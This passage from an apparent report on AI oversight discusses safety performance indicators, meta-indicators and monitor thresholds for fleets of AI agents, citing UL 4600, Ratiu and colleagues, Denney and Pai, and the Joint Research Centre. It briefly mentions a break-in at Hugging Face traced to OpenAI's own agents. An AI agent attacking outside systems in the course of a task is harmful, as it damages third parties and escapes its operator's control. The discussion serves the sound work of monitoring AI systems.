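UL 4600 addresses part of this problem by requiring leading indicators, which warn of serious harm before it occurs, as well as lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened. It also requires developers to consider whether the indicators need to change when they update the software. An AI operator could similarly repeat the sampling and seeded tests when it introduces a new model or retrains a monitor.

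Ratiu and colleagues propose a further check called a meta-indicator. One of their examples is triggered when the system causes a loss without a warning from any lower-level indicator. The operator would then have to improve the indicators as well as repair the fault. The Hugging Face break-in would have triggered this meta-indicator if OpenAI had used such indicators, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents with its own tools.

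These ideas are still largely proposals. Ratiu and colleagues describe their paper as initial work and did not test the approach on a real fleet. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a related method for using measurements from operation to update the estimate of risk in the safety case. They illustrate it with autonomous aircraft taxiing, a far more predictable task than writing software.

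Indicators also take effort to maintain. *Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that irrelevant indicators waste money, distract from real hazards and lead managers to run an organisation by its numbers. An AI company that set a target for the number of alerts would risk this, because it could meet the target by raising the alert threshold.

Pressure to be useful can weaken an indicator just as it can weaken a monitor. When the invented company finds six unsafe actions in a week, it will be tempted to raise the limit to seven. The record of changes should cover the limits on indicators too. The company should also decide, before the limit is first breached, whether it will respond by restoring the old threshold, restricting the agents or pausing them.
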